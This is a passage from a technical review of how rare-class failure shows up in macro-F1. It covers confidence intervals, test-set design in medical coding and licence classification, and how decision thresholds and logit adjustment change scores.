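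With 60 posts, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 60% to 83%. The researchers also judged the model's labels instead of each labelling the posts from scratch, which probably made agreement easier. After discussing their differences, they judged 89.2% of the labels to be right, but that figure doesn't show how uncertain some of the decisions were.

Ambiguity affects macro-F1 more than accuracy because even a small share of a large class can be large relative to a rare class. Suppose the annotators of the worked example had labelled 1% of the A items, seven in all, as E. A perfect model would label those seven items A, and they would count as mistakes. Accuracy would be 0.993. But the test set would have 17 items labelled E, of which the model finds ten, so its F1 on E would be 0.74 and its macro-F1 0.947. These scores would look like those of a model that neglects a rare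 class, although this model has made no mistakes.

### Small support and confidence intervals

Correcting one E item that Model 2 labels A would raise its accuracy by only 0.001 but its macro-F1 by about 0.010. Chance can easily cause such a change. If the model's true recall on E is 70%, it would usually recognise between four and nine items in a new sample of ten E items. With the same number of false alarms, its F1 on E would then range from 0.31 to 0.58.

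A confidence interval shows how much the whole score could vary in this way. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated test sets, captures the true value 95% of the time. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, derived one for macro-F1 with the delta method, which approximates a complicated score by adding up the small effects of individual items. For K classes, let F be the F1 of a class and S its support plus the number of times the model predicts it. The formula then amounts to four steps:

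1. Give each correct item the value 2(1 − F) / (K × S), using the F and S of its class. This is roughly how much macro-F1 would rise with one more such item.
2. Give each mistake the value −(F/S + F′/S′) / K, where F and S belong to the true class and F′ and S′ to the predicted class.
3. Square all the values, add them up and take the square root. The result is the standard error.
4. The interval is macro-F1 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

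For Model 2, the standard error of macro-F1 is 0.031, so the interval runs from 0.625 to 0.745. The interval for its accuracy is much narrower, from 0.843 to 0.885. The 22 items that belong to E or receive the label E account for about 61% of the sum of squares in step 3. Adding E items would therefore narrow the macro-F1 interval, but adding A items would barely change it.

The method's 95% confidence interval is unreliable when the test set is small. In a simulation by Takahashi and colleagues with three classes split 80%, 10% and 10%, the interval contained the true macro-F1 79.0% of the time with 25 test items, 91.4% with 100 and 94.4% with 500. Long-tailed test sets often have more than 500 items, but their rare classes may still have only a few each.

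The method also fails for classes that a model never gets right. Model 1's interval is 0.364 to 0.419, narrower than Model 2's, because D and E have an F1 of zero and add almost nothing to the standard error. But missing all ten E items doesn't prove that the model always misses class E, since a model with a true recall of 26% would miss all ten about one time in twenty.

The main alternative is the percentile bootstrap, which da Cruz Filho and colleagues used. They drew 1,000 random samples of the test prompts, each the size of the original set and with repeats allowed, and recomputed macro-F1 for each sample. The middle 95% of the scores formed the interval, which was 0.524 to 0.586 for Llama Guard 3. On a separate set of 3,000 prompts worded to evade detection, DistilBERT scored 0.618 (interval 0.594 to 0.641) and the smaller Llama Guard 3 scored 0.598 (0.575 to 0.618). Because these intervals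 overlap, the researchers claimed only that DistilBERT matched Llama Guard 3 on these prompts. This is cautious, since both models answered the same prompts and an interval for the difference between their scores would be a more sensitive test.

The bootstrap also can't help when a class has no correctly classified items, because every redrawn sample has none too. But *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* tested several interval methods on 12 classification tasks and found the percentile bootstrap the most robust. Intervals came close to their stated coverage with about 50 test items for accuracy and about three times as many for macro recall. With 50 items, 18 of the 23 worst failures for macro recall came from imbalanced test sets. None of these tasks had more than six classes, so a label set with hundreds of classes would probably need far more data.

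Both methods assume that test items are independent. Takahashi and colleagues illustrate their method with about 59,000 half-minute sleep recordings, on which one model's macro-F1 has an interval of 0.801 to 0.809. But the recordings came from only 62 people, and recordings from the same person resemble each other, so the interval is probably too narrow. *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026), which classifies where proteins sit within cells, avoids this problem by resampling whole genes instead of single cells. It gives no intervals for individual classes, because some contain as few as two genes.

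Sampling noise can explain a surprising score on one rare class or a small difference between two models, but not the gap between Model 1's accuracy of 0.866 and its macro-F1 of 0.391.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Four tests give different results depending on the cause:

| Test | Too few training examples | Hard class | Ambiguous labels | Few test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot F1 against training count | F1 rises with the count | Low F1 at any count | Low F1 at any count | Wide scatter among rare classes |
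| Add training examples to one class | Clear gain | Small gain | Little gain | Change lies within the interval |
| Have two people label the same items | They agree | They mostly agree | They often disagree | Too few items to tell |
| See where the errors go | Towards frequent classes | Towards look-alikes of any size | Both ways between the same classes | No stable pattern |

The easiest test is to plot each class's F1 against its training count. This works best when the test set has equal numbers of each class, since F1 otherwise rises with a class's share of the test set. A clear upward slope suggests that training count matters, and classes far from the trend are worth checking. In the safety study, self-harm would stand out as a scarce category with a high score. But a slope doesn't prove that scarcity is the cause, because rare classes may also be harder. Training the same network on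 balanced data, where possible, shows how hard each class is when none is scarce.

Changing the number of examples in one class directly tests whether scarcity causes its low score. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) did this with the cats in CIFAR-10, using training that protects privacy by limiting how much any single image can affect the model. Cats were the worst class even with balanced data. With only 10% of the cat images, about 500, accuracy on cats fell to zero while overall accuracy was still about 75%. Cats therefore score low on the skewed data both because they are hard to classify and because they are scarce. Ordinary training would probably do less badly, because it lets a few images have more influence.

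Adding training data can also help identify the cause of a low macro-F1. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues added 22,332 prompts to the training set of their small network, F1 on self-harm rose from 0.573 to 0.645, while macro-F1 barely changed (0.422 to 0.427). This suggests that self-harm was short of examples and that most of the other categories had a different problem. The result comes from one run, and the self-harm score is based on 100 test prompts, so the gain could be partly chance.

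To measure human agreement on the same scale as the model, one can treat one person's labels as the truth and compute the other person's F1 on each class. Either person's labels can serve as the truth, because swapping them only swaps false positives with false negatives, which leaves F1 unchanged. If the model's F1 on a class is close to this figure, more training data is unlikely to help much. The figure isn't a strict upper limit, since labels that several people have settled by discussion may be more consistent than one person's. The sample that both people label needs enough rare items, and a random 100 items from the worked example would contain only about one E. Choosing items by the model's labels gives more items from the rare classes, but it leaves out those that the model missed.

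Comparing how often a model predicts each label with how often the label occurs is an easy first check on the direction of its errors, though the result is easy to misread. Model 1 predicts C, D and E six times for 100 items, which fits a bias towards frequent classes. Model 2 predicts them 132 times, which does not. In the safety study, violent and nonviolent crime were each mistaken for the other, which suggests that the boundary between them is unclear.

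Most missed harmful prompts in that study were classified as "safe", the largest class in training. This alone doesn't show a bias towards the head, because the teacher made the same kind of error without having trained on those prompts. A decision threshold that is too high would also have this effect, since the answer is "safe" when no category passes it. There is better evidence of bias in the small network, which flagged only 26.0% of harmful prompts in the run without extra weights, down from 48.7%. The skew in its training data did therefore push its answers towards "safe".

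## How test sets and reporting show or hide rare-class failure

Distinguishing a scarce class from a hard one requires a separate score for each class, measured on enough test items from that class. Many published evaluations have neither the separate scores nor enough items. Researchers choose which labels to test, how to draw the test items and which classes to average over, and these choices can change macro-F1 more than a better model would.

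Medical coding illustrates most of these choices. After a hospital stay, a trained coder reads the patient's notes and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and researchers use for health statistics. A patient can have many codes, so the task is multi-label. The American version of ICD-10, the tenth edition, has more than 70,000 codes. Most public research uses MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two collections of records from one American hospital.

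### Testing only the common labels

Leaving the tail classes out of an evaluation hides any failure on them. In the worked example, one could average the F1 scores of A and B alone, or go further and remove the 100 tail items from the test set.

| Macro-F1 over | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All five classes | 0.391 | 0.685 |
| A and B, all 1,000 items | 0.888 | 0.870 |
| A and B, without the tail items | 0.933 | 0.884 |

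Model 2 leads by 0.294 on the score over all classes but trails on both restricted scores. Removing the tail items helps Model 1 most, because 94 of its 134 mistakes were on those items.

Clinical coding researchers do the same when they test only the 50 most frequent codes. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) looked at 25 studies, without claiming to be a systematic review. Eleven gave no results for the full code set, and another four gave both full-set and top-50 results but stressed the top-50 ones. In MIMIC-III, the 50 most common codes make up only 33.92% of all code occurrences, and no hospital stay has all its codes among them. The top 800 codes include every code for only 20.48% of stays.

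Testing on only the 50 most common codes can change which model looks better. CAML, a 2018 neural network that identifies the relevant words separately for each code, had a macro-F1 of 0.532 on those codes, below the 0.576 of a plainer network. On the full set of about 8,900 codes, CAML scored 0.088 and the plainer network 0.042.

*Towards Semi-Structured Automatic ICD Coding via Tree-based Contrastive Learning* (2023) uses three versions of MIMIC-III: the 50 most frequent codes, 50 codes that each occur fewer than ten times, and all 8,692 codes. The rare-code version tests the tail, but it leaves out the frequent codes that compete with rare ones in practice, so a good score there doesn't show that a model would find the same codes among thousands.

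Merging detailed labels into broad ones also shortens the tail. *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives* (Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on Danish hospital records. With a million patients in the training data, the model had a micro-F1 of 70.1% and a macro-F1 of 43.6% on broad disease categories. On the most detailed codes, which are about ten times as numerous, micro-F1 was 54.6% and macro-F1 was 10.1%. Before training, the researchers removed every case with a category that occurs fewer than ten times in the whole data set, so even the 10.1% doesn't measure performance on the very rarest diagnoses.

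A shorter list of possible answers raises the scores even when the test items stay the same. In *Code Like Humans* (2025), Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues built a system in which a language model looks up codes in the official index, as human coders do. They tested it on notes whose codes human reviewers had verified. When one version chose from only the codes that occur in those notes, about 1,000 in all, it had a micro-F1 of 0.38 and a macro-F1 of 0.24. When it chose from all 70,000 codes, these fell to 0.32 and 0.14. The short list limits the system to codes that will turn up, which no hospital coder knows in advance.

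### Classes with no test items

Sometimes a class on the label list has no items in the test set. Its F1 is then zero if the model ever predicts it and undefined if not. If the worked example had no E items, Model 2 would still label 12 other items E and get an F1 of zero for that class, while Model 1 would never predict E, so its F1 would be undefined. There are three ways to average the class scores in this case.

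| Treatment of class E | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero for both models | 0.393 | 0.590 |
| Leave it out for both models | 0.491 | 0.737 |
| Count it only if the model predicts it | 0.491 | 0.590 |

The last row shows scikit-learn's default for single-label tasks, which is to average over the labels that occur in either the true answers or the predictions. The two models' scores are then averaged over different numbers of labels, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.197 or 0.246 to 0.099. Passing the function an explicit list of labels prevents this.

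The first two rows differ by a factor of 5/4 for both models, so switching between them changes the numbers but not the ranking. However, with E left out, Model 2's 12 false alarms for E count only as missed items of the other classes, no longer as a failure on E.

Absent classes almost certainly explain a well-known correction in medical coding. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), which retrained and compared the field's leading models, reported that earlier work had calculated macro-F1 "sub-optimally" and that correcting this doubled the score. The usual formula, as *Effective Medical Code Prediction via Label Internal Alignment* (2023) gives it, adds up the F1 scores of the codes and divides by the size of the whole label set. That is the ordinary definition of macro-F1, and it goes wrong in the following way:

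1. A code with no test documents adds zero to the sum, even if the model rightly never predicts it.
2. It still adds one to the number of codes in the denominator.
3. If half the codes have no test documents, a perfect model scores 0.5.
4. Dividing by the number of codes that do occur doubles every model's score.

Confusing macro-F1 with F1 of averages can't explain the doubling. F1 of averages is never lower than macro-F1, so correcting the mix-up could only lower the result or leave it unchanged.

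Random sampling could easily leave this many codes out of the test set. If the test set is a random tenth of the documents, a code that occurs in ten documents has a 35% chance of not appearing in it, and a code that occurs in two has an 81% chance.

The correction didn't make any model better at rare codes, and the same study found that all the models still struggled with them. In the Danish study, macro-F1 rose from 25.6% to 47.3% on the same test set as the training data grew from 50,000 to 1.8 million patients. This was a real improvement, although the final model still never predicted 20.1% of the categories.

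### Random, stratified and balanced test sets

A random split leaves the number of test items in each class to chance. A stratified split sets that number by dividing each class between training and test data in the same proportion. For a class with 20 items and a 10% test set, a stratified split always gives two test items, while a random split gives two on average and none about 12% of the time.

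Stratification is harder in multi-label data because moving a document to another split moves all its codes. A common procedure assigns the documents with the rarest label first, while the splits can still be balanced. Documents from the same patient also have to stay in the same split, or the model may recognise a patient it has already seen. The version of MIMIC-III used in *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) has 52,723 documents from 41,126 patients. That paper takes its splits from the 2023 replication, so many current results use the same splits.

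Stratified sampling keeps more classes in the test set and makes two evaluations easier to compare. But it can't make a class's score precise when the class has only two test items, because recall can then only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Cross-validation eventually tests on all 20 items by holding out a different part of the data each time, although it requires training the model several times.

A class-balanced test set contains the same number of items from every class. ImageNet-LT's, for example, has 50 images per class. Accuracy on such a test set equals macro recall. Model 1's accuracy would fall from 0.866 to 0.387, making its poor performance clear, and Model 2's would be 0.758.

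Like prevalence calibration, a balanced test set makes false alarms for rare classes look less serious than they are in practice. Model 2's precision on E would rise from 37% to 91%. A biologist who relied on the balanced figure to find a rare species would discover that most of the model's detections were wrong. Balanced test sets also need enough rare items. ImageNet-LT has enough because its rare classes were made rare artificially, by discarding images.

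### AUC-ROC and average precision

F1 depends on the decision threshold, and Gan and colleagues criticise coding studies that use 0.5 without giving a reason. They recommend also reporting scores that don't need a threshold.

AUC-ROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For one code, this curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. The false positive rate is the share of documents without the code that the model flags. The area is the probability that a random document with the code scores higher than a random document without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. Macro AUC-ROC is the unweighted mean over the codes.

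Average precision uses the same scores to rank the documents from highest to lowest. Each document that has the code contributes one value, the precision among the documents ranked at or above it. Average precision is the mean of these values, and random guessing gives roughly the prevalence of the code. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of average precision over the codes.

AUC-ROC and average precision can differ greatly for a rare code. Suppose 10 notes have a code and 10,000 don't, and the model ranks 100 of the notes without the code first, then the ten with it, then the rest. Each of the ten ranks above 99% of the notes without the code, so AUC-ROC is 0.99. But precision is only 1/101 at the first correct note and 10/110 at the last, so average precision is 0.05, and no threshold gives an F1 above 0.17. If 10,000 notes had the code and the model still ranked 100 notes without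 it first, AUC-ROC would still be 0.99, but average precision would be 0.95.

Gan and colleagues point to this pattern in the 2023 replication. PLM-ICD, a language model pretrained on biomedical text and then trained on hospital notes, was the best of the six models. Its macro AUC-ROC was above 95% on all three data sets, and its MAP was below 70%. Someone who saw only the AUC-ROC would think the task nearly solved. AUC-ROC is undefined for a code with no test documents, so the macro average has to leave out such codes.

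Gan and colleagues' second example of a changed ranking uses the same six models. By macro AUC-ROC, a plain convolutional network came fourth on the top 50 codes and last on the full set. They call the correlation between the two rankings low, which seems too strong, since PLM-ICD came first in both and the rank correlation works out at 0.77.

MAP can refer to two calculations, which complicates comparing it with AUC-ROC. Gan and colleagues describe the mean of average precision over codes, while Edin and colleagues rank all the codes for each patient, compute average precision, and then take the mean over patients. The second version counts a frequent code every time it occurs, so it behaves more like micro-F1. On the most detailed Danish codes, this version of MAP was 66.5% while macro-F1 was 10.1%. If the MAP figures for PLM-ICD were computed this way, they understate its trouble with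 rare codes.

### Scores by frequency group

Macro-F1 can itself hide failure on the tail if the tail has few classes. The 136 tail classes of ImageNet-LT can't contribute more than 0.136 to an average over 1,000 classes. Reporting a separate macro-F1 for each frequency group avoids this. In the worked example, macro-F1 on the head (A and B) is 0.888 for Model 1 and 0.870 for Model 2. On the tail, it is 0.061 for Model 1 and 0.562 for Model 2.

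Researchers put the boundaries between groups in different places. The third row of the table describes the hydropower study, which classifies paragraphs of licences.

| Training examples per class | Rare | Middle | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | under 20 | 20 to 100 | over 100 |
| Medical codes, Yock and colleagues | 0 to 100 | 101 to 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Hydropower licences | 1 to 5 | 6 to 20 | over 20 |

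A class with 50 training examples would be rare in the second row, medium in the first and common in the third. Results also depend on whether the score within each group is a macro average. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) pool the counts of all codes in a group and compute micro-F1, so a code with 90 training examples can outweigh several with one or two.

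Yock and colleagues chose 150 hospital notes so that 50 had a rare code, 50 had an uncommon code but no rare one, and 50 had only common codes. They compared PLM-ICD with CodeSeeker, the look-up system of Motzfeldt and colleagues, here running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6. A second test used 153 notes with codes for injuries and their external causes. The guidelines require several matching codes for such injuries, such as one for a fracture, one for the fall that caused it and one for the place where it happened.

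| Micro-F1 | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, 150 notes | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| CodeSeeker, 150 notes | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| PLM-ICD, injury notes | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker, injury notes | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |

On the 150 notes, scoring common and rare codes separately shows a difference that an overall score would blur. PLM-ICD is slightly better on common codes but far worse on rare ones, where the confidence intervals are far apart (0.17 to 0.28 against 0.50 to 0.61). Motzfeldt and colleagues' own test, which used a different language model, had shown a more modest version of this pattern. PLM-ICD scored higher on micro-F1, 0.48 to 0.43, and their system scored higher on macro-F1, 0.28 to 0.25.

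Grouping codes by frequency doesn't reveal failures unrelated to frequency. CodeSeeker scores close to zero on the injury notes in all three frequency groups because its fixed procedure seldom retrieves the companion codes. This pattern shows up only when codes are grouped by type. Edin and colleagues found a similar split in the Danish records among codes with more than 1,000 training examples. Codes that hospitals used mainly for a patient's main diagnosis had an average F1 above 0.7, while those that were secondary diagnoses in more than 80% of cases averaged below 0.5.

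Part of that second gap comes from the test labels. Danish hospitals received little or no payment for many secondary diagnoses, and staff often left them out. Staff recorded 389 cases of suicidal behaviour or self-harm in the test set. With a low decision threshold, the model found 64.5% of these and flagged another 917. Edin and colleagues read 50 of the extra cases and judged 86% to be correct. Against the recorded labels, the model's F1 is about 0.32. If 86% of all 917 were correct, it would be about 0.89. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out any cases that both the staff and the model missed, but it shows how a model can seem unable to recognise a code that staff rarely record.

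### A test set with 53 of 135 categories

Licences for American hydropower dams oblige the operators to protect the environment, for example by building fish passages or monitoring water quality. *Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents* (Yoon, Ruggles and colleagues, 2026) sorts the paragraphs of these licences into 135 categories of obligation, and a paragraph can have several categories or none. The training data are licences from 2014 to 2016. The test data are 21 licences from 2017, with 5,860 paragraphs, of which 753 contain an obligation. Splitting by year imitates real use, where a system has to deal with new licences, but it gives no control over which categories appear in the test data, and only 53 of the 135 did.

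Yoon and colleagues compared three systems:

- The BERT pipeline uses one fine-tuned BERT model to find paragraphs with an obligation and another to assign the categories.
- The retrieval pipeline finds the 25 category definitions most similar to the paragraph and gives them to a language model with 20 billion parameters, along with five worked examples. The language model decides which categories apply.
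- The hybrid uses BERT to find the paragraphs and the retrieval method to classify them.

Macro-F1 averages over all 135 categories, so it can't exceed 53/135, or 0.393. The last column below removes this ceiling by averaging over the 53 categories alone, using the paper's scores by frequency group.

| System | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1, all categories | Macro-F1, 53 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.477 | 0.129 | 0.325 |
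| Retrieval | 0.416 | 0.141 | 0.356 |
| Hybrid | 0.524 | 0.160 | 0.404 |

The paper also gives the macro-F1 ceiling as 0.396, which is 53/134, and its macro-F1 scores fit a denominator of 134 slightly better than 135. The difference between the two denominators is trivial, but knowing the ceiling matters, because a macro-F1 of 0.141 looks terrible on its own and only mediocre against a maximum of 0.396.

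Yoon and colleagues treat micro-F1 as the main score because absent categories don't lower it. That solves the problem at a high price, since micro-F1 also gives little weight to the rare categories that the retrieval method is meant to help with. Averaging over the 53 categories would have removed the ceiling and kept the equal weights. The frequency groups, which do cover only those 53, are the most informative part of the results:

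| Training examples | Categories | In the test set | BERT | Retrieval | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.556 | 0.619 |
| 1 to 5 | 26 | 6 | 0.000 | 0.277 | 0.342 |
| 6 to 20 | 34 | 12 | 0.202 | 0.239 | 0.255 |
| Over 20 | 34 | 33 | 0.448 | 0.400 | 0.457 |

BERT does better than retrieval on the common categories but scores zero on the eight rarest. For the two categories without training examples, this was inevitable. Yoon and colleagues say the same of the categories with one to five examples, but BERT did see those in training. Its zero there is an experimental result that a lower threshold or a different training method might have changed.

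Retrieval scores highest on the zero-example group, but the evidence is weakest there because only two of the group's 41 categories occur in the test set. The average of 0.556 could mean that one category scored 1.00 and the other 0.11. It doesn't measure how well retrieval would do on the other 39 categories, and it leaves out false alarms for them.

Those two categories also affect the overall ranking. The F1 scores of all 53 categories add up to 18.8 for retrieval and 17.2 for BERT, a lead of 1.6. Retrieval gains 1.1 on the two zero-example categories, 1.7 on the six with one to five examples and 0.4 on the middle group, and loses 1.6 on the common ones. Without the eight rarest categories, BERT would have the higher macro-F1. Retrieval can clearly label categories BERT never learned, but its lead in macro-F1 depends on too few categories to be reliable.

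The study also shows the effect of leaving out test items that have no label. When Yoon and colleagues gave BERT's second stage only the paragraphs that really contained an obligation, it scored a micro-F1 of 0.660, compared with 0.477 for the full pipeline, where the first stage sent on 406 paragraphs with no obligation and missed 60 that had one.

### Which choices show the gap

| Choice | Effect on the scores | What happens to rare-class failure |
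|---|---|---|
| Testing only common labels | Raises them, can reverse a ranking | Hidden |
| Merging labels or deleting the rarest | Raises them, macro-F1 most | Hidden |
| Leaving absent classes out of the average | Multiplies macro-F1 by the same factor for every model | No change, apart from the number |
| Stratified sampling | Makes them steadier | Easier to measure |
| Class-balanced test set | Makes accuracy equal to macro recall | Misses show, false alarms mostly don't |
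| Macro AUC-ROC alone | Stays high despite many false alarms | Mostly hidden |
| Scores by frequency group | Splits one average into several | Shown, if each group has enough test classes |

Readers can undo a change that affects only the reported score if the paper states how many classes the label set has, how many of them occur in the test set, and which ones the average covers. Yoon and colleagues give all three, so readers can convert their 0.141 into 0.356. A score on the top 50 codes can't be converted this way because the results for the thousands of other codes are missing.

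## Thresholds and rebalanced training

A classifier gives each label a score, and a decision rule turns the scores into predictions. If the scores separate a rare class well but the rule hardly ever picks it, a better rule can recover the lost F1 without retraining. If the scores don't separate the rare class from the others, only better training or more data will help. Changing the rule on a trained model therefore gives an estimate of how much of the gap between common and rare classes comes from the rule and how much from what the model has learned.

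### Why a threshold of 0.5 silences rare labels

Multi-label classifiers usually predict a label when its probability exceeds 0.5. For a label with a prevalence of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so an item's features must be 99 times more likely with the label than without it for the probability to reach 0.5. If they are 20 times more likely, the probability is only 20/119, or 0.17. That is 17 times the average, but the classifier still doesn't predict the label, just as it wouldn't if it had found no evidence. For a label with a prevalence of 40%, like "earn" in the Reuters articles, a factor of 1.5 is enough.

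### The threshold that maximises F1

The best threshold for a label's F1 is half of the highest F1 that the label can reach, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved. The result assumes calibrated probabilities, which means that 20% of the items with a probability of 0.2 really have the label, and so on for every other value. A short calculation shows where the half comes from:

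1. Sort the items by their probability of having the label, and predict the label for one item after another from the top.
2. F1 is 2TP / (n + b), where n is the label's support and b is the number of predictions so far.
3. One more prediction always adds 1 to the denominator. If the item has the label with probability p, the prediction adds 2p to the numerator on average.
4. Adding 2p to the top of a fraction and 1 to the bottom raises the fraction only if 2p is larger than the fraction itself. The next prediction therefore raises F1 only if p is greater than F1/2.
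5. F1 peaks when p has fallen to half of the current F1.

When predicted probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes a label's F1 is half its best F1, so it is never above 0.5. It is 0.45 for a label whose best F1 is 0.90 and 0.10 for one whose best F1 is 0.20. Rare labels tend to have low F1 scores, so their best thresholds are usually the furthest below 0.5.

The threshold also depends on the other items in the batch, which makes a single decision awkward to explain. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the best policy is to predict the label. If there are many other items, all with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is 0.33, so the item doesn't get the label.

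The rule can explain a result in Musayev (2026), *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*. Musayev trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. Its F1 on fraud was 0.861 with a threshold of 0.5, and barely changed, to 0.859, when the threshold was chosen on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training for such choices). Across 45 other two-class tasks, the same procedure raised the F1 of random forests by an average of 0.101. Musayev attributes the difference to the extreme imbalance of the fraud data. A simpler explanation is that the best threshold under the rule is half of 0.86, or 0.43, which is already close to 0.5. The thresholds that the procedure chose averaged 0.42.

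Musayev also expected poorly calibrated models to gain most from tuning, but found almost no correlation between calibration error and gain (r = −0.09). The rule makes this less surprising, because even a perfectly calibrated model gains a lot from a lower threshold if its best F1 is low.

### Labels the model knows nothing about

Suppose a model has learned nothing about a label, so it gives every item the same probability, the label's prevalence q. Half of the expected F1 is then less than q, no matter how many items have already been assigned the label. By the rule above, each further prediction raises F1, so the best policy is to predict the label for every item. This gives an F1 of 2q / (1 + q). With a prevalence of 1%, that is 0.02/1.01, or 0.0198, compared with 0 for never predicting the label.

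A higher macro-F1 does not necessarily mean that a model has more skill. Suppose a task has 100 labels, and the model knows nothing about 50 of them, each with a prevalence of 1%. Tuning the thresholds for macro-F1 assigns all 50 of those labels to every document. This raises the score by about 0.01, but on average one in 100 of the added labels is correct.

Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem when assigning 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. Their model compressed the vocabulary, which can erase the rare words that identify a rare term. With thresholds tuned for macro-F1, it assigned several very rare terms to more than a third of the test articles. One was "Platypus", with a best F1 of 0.0005 and a threshold of 0.0002, compared with 0.92 and 0.46 for "Humans". These absurd predictions were hard to see in an average over thousands of labels.

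The same thing can happen early in training, when a model has learned little about any label. *Interim Report on Human-Guided Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization with Multi-Fidelity Sprints* (2025) describes a threshold that was tuned at that stage on very few positive examples and came out so low that it filtered out almost nothing. Such cases are easy to spot by comparing predicted and actual label frequencies.

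### Adjusting scores for class frequency

In a single-label task, the usual rule is to choose the class with the highest score. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, correct the scores for class frequency in one of two ways. (A logit is a class's score before the model converts the scores into probabilities.)

- After training, subtract the logarithm of each class's prevalence from its score, then choose the highest.
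- During training, add the logarithm of the prevalence to each score inside the loss, and leave it out when the model makes predictions. This is the same loss as Balanced Softmax.

In the earlier Bayes example, the item's features favoured E, but prevalences of 0.01 for E and 0.70 for A left the odds of E over A at only 0.29 to 1. The logarithms of these prevalences are −4.61 and −0.36. Subtracting them from the class scores raises E's score by 4.61 and A's by 0.36. E's relative gain of 4.25 multiplies its odds by 70, which brings them to 20 to 1 and changes the prediction to E.

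Using both corrections on one model would multiply the odds by 70 twice, so Menon and colleagues advise against it. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model of a network, training with the adjusted loss is equivalent to ordinary training followed by a shift of the scores. In a real network the two methods can give different results, because the loss also affects the features the network learns.

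Logit adjustment maximises macro recall, and the rule that maximises macro-F1 can be very different. The table gives the expected results of three rules for the earlier single-measurement classifier, with 700 A items and ten E items. The average measurement is two standard deviations higher for E than for A.

| Rule | Label as E if its probability exceeds | E items found, of 10 | A items labelled E | F1 for E | Macro recall | Macro-F1 |
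|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely class | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Best F1 for E | 0.18 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Full logit adjustment | 0.014 | 8.4 | 111 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The best threshold for F1 is half of 0.36, as the rule predicts. Full adjustment gives the highest macro recall but a lower macro-F1 than no adjustment, because of the 111 false alarms. Multiplying the logarithms by about 0.36 before subtracting them would give the middle row. Menon and colleagues include such a strength factor, but they do so because neural networks' probabilities are often badly calibrated.

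### How much of the gap is in the rule

Adjusting the scores after training does not change the network, so any change in the results comes from the decision rule. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) adjusted scores this way in *Generalised Balanced Softmax* on three image collections, including Places-LT, a long-tailed set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The table shows recall on test sets with equal numbers of images per class.

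| Data set | Head, before | Head, after | Tail, before | Tail, after | All, before | All, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 66.0% | 61.4% | 8.8% | 28.2% | 44.9% | 50.3% |
| Places-LT | 38.5% | 36.1% | 3.5% | 17.9% | 22.7% | 29.2% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 75.3% | 69.3% | 60.0% | 69.8% | 64.7% | 69.5% |

The adjustment removed the whole gap between head and tail classes on iNaturalist, about half of it on Places-LT, and about two fifths on ImageNet-LT. The head classes lost between two and six points on each dataset.

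A stronger adjustment can nearly close the gap between head and tail recall on Places-LT too, but this doesn't mean that the model has learned the tail as well as the head. When Zhu and colleagues raised the strength of the training-time version from 1.3 to 1.6, tail recall rose from 24.7% to 29.4%, while head recall fell from 34.9% to 31.2% and overall recall fell slightly. At a strength of 1.3, recall in every group was between 82% and 86% on the training images, compared with 25% to 35% on new images. Most of the remaining error is a failure to generalise, which affects the head as well as the tail.

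Adjustment barely helps the rarest classes if the network has learned almost nothing about them. Zhu and colleagues also cut individual objects out of photographs to make a data set of 1,203 classes, whose largest class has 50,550 times as many training images as its smallest. On this data set, Balanced Softmax raised recall on the medium classes from 9.0% to 23.9%, but recall on the tail classes only from 0.3% to 2.4%.

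Logit adjustment also assumes that the network's features for a class are distributed the same way in new items as in training items. Shi, Wei and Li (2025) point out in *LIFT+* that this assumption fails when training has distorted the features of tail classes, and a shift based on class frequencies can't repair the distortion.

### What rebalanced training changes

**Class weights** multiply the loss on rare-class examples. A common choice for a yes-or-no label is the ratio of negative to positive examples. *Multilingual Polarization Detection Using Transformer-Based Models with Class Weighting and Threshold Tuning* (2026) classifies polarising text by its target. Its weights for the English data range from 1.73 for political targets to 41.95 for gender or sexuality.

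A weight of w makes a model learn odds that are w times too high. A threshold of 0.5 on the weighted model therefore corresponds to a true probability of 1/(1 + w), which is 2.3% for a weight of 41.95. With this choice of weight, the cut-off is always the label's prevalence, so the model predicts the label whenever it is likelier than average. This cut-off is good for macro recall but usually too low for F1. The polarisation paper then searched for a better threshold for each label, which raised macro-F1 by 0.87 to 5.98 points. It chose these thresholds on the validation set, so the gain is optimistic if it was measured on the same set.

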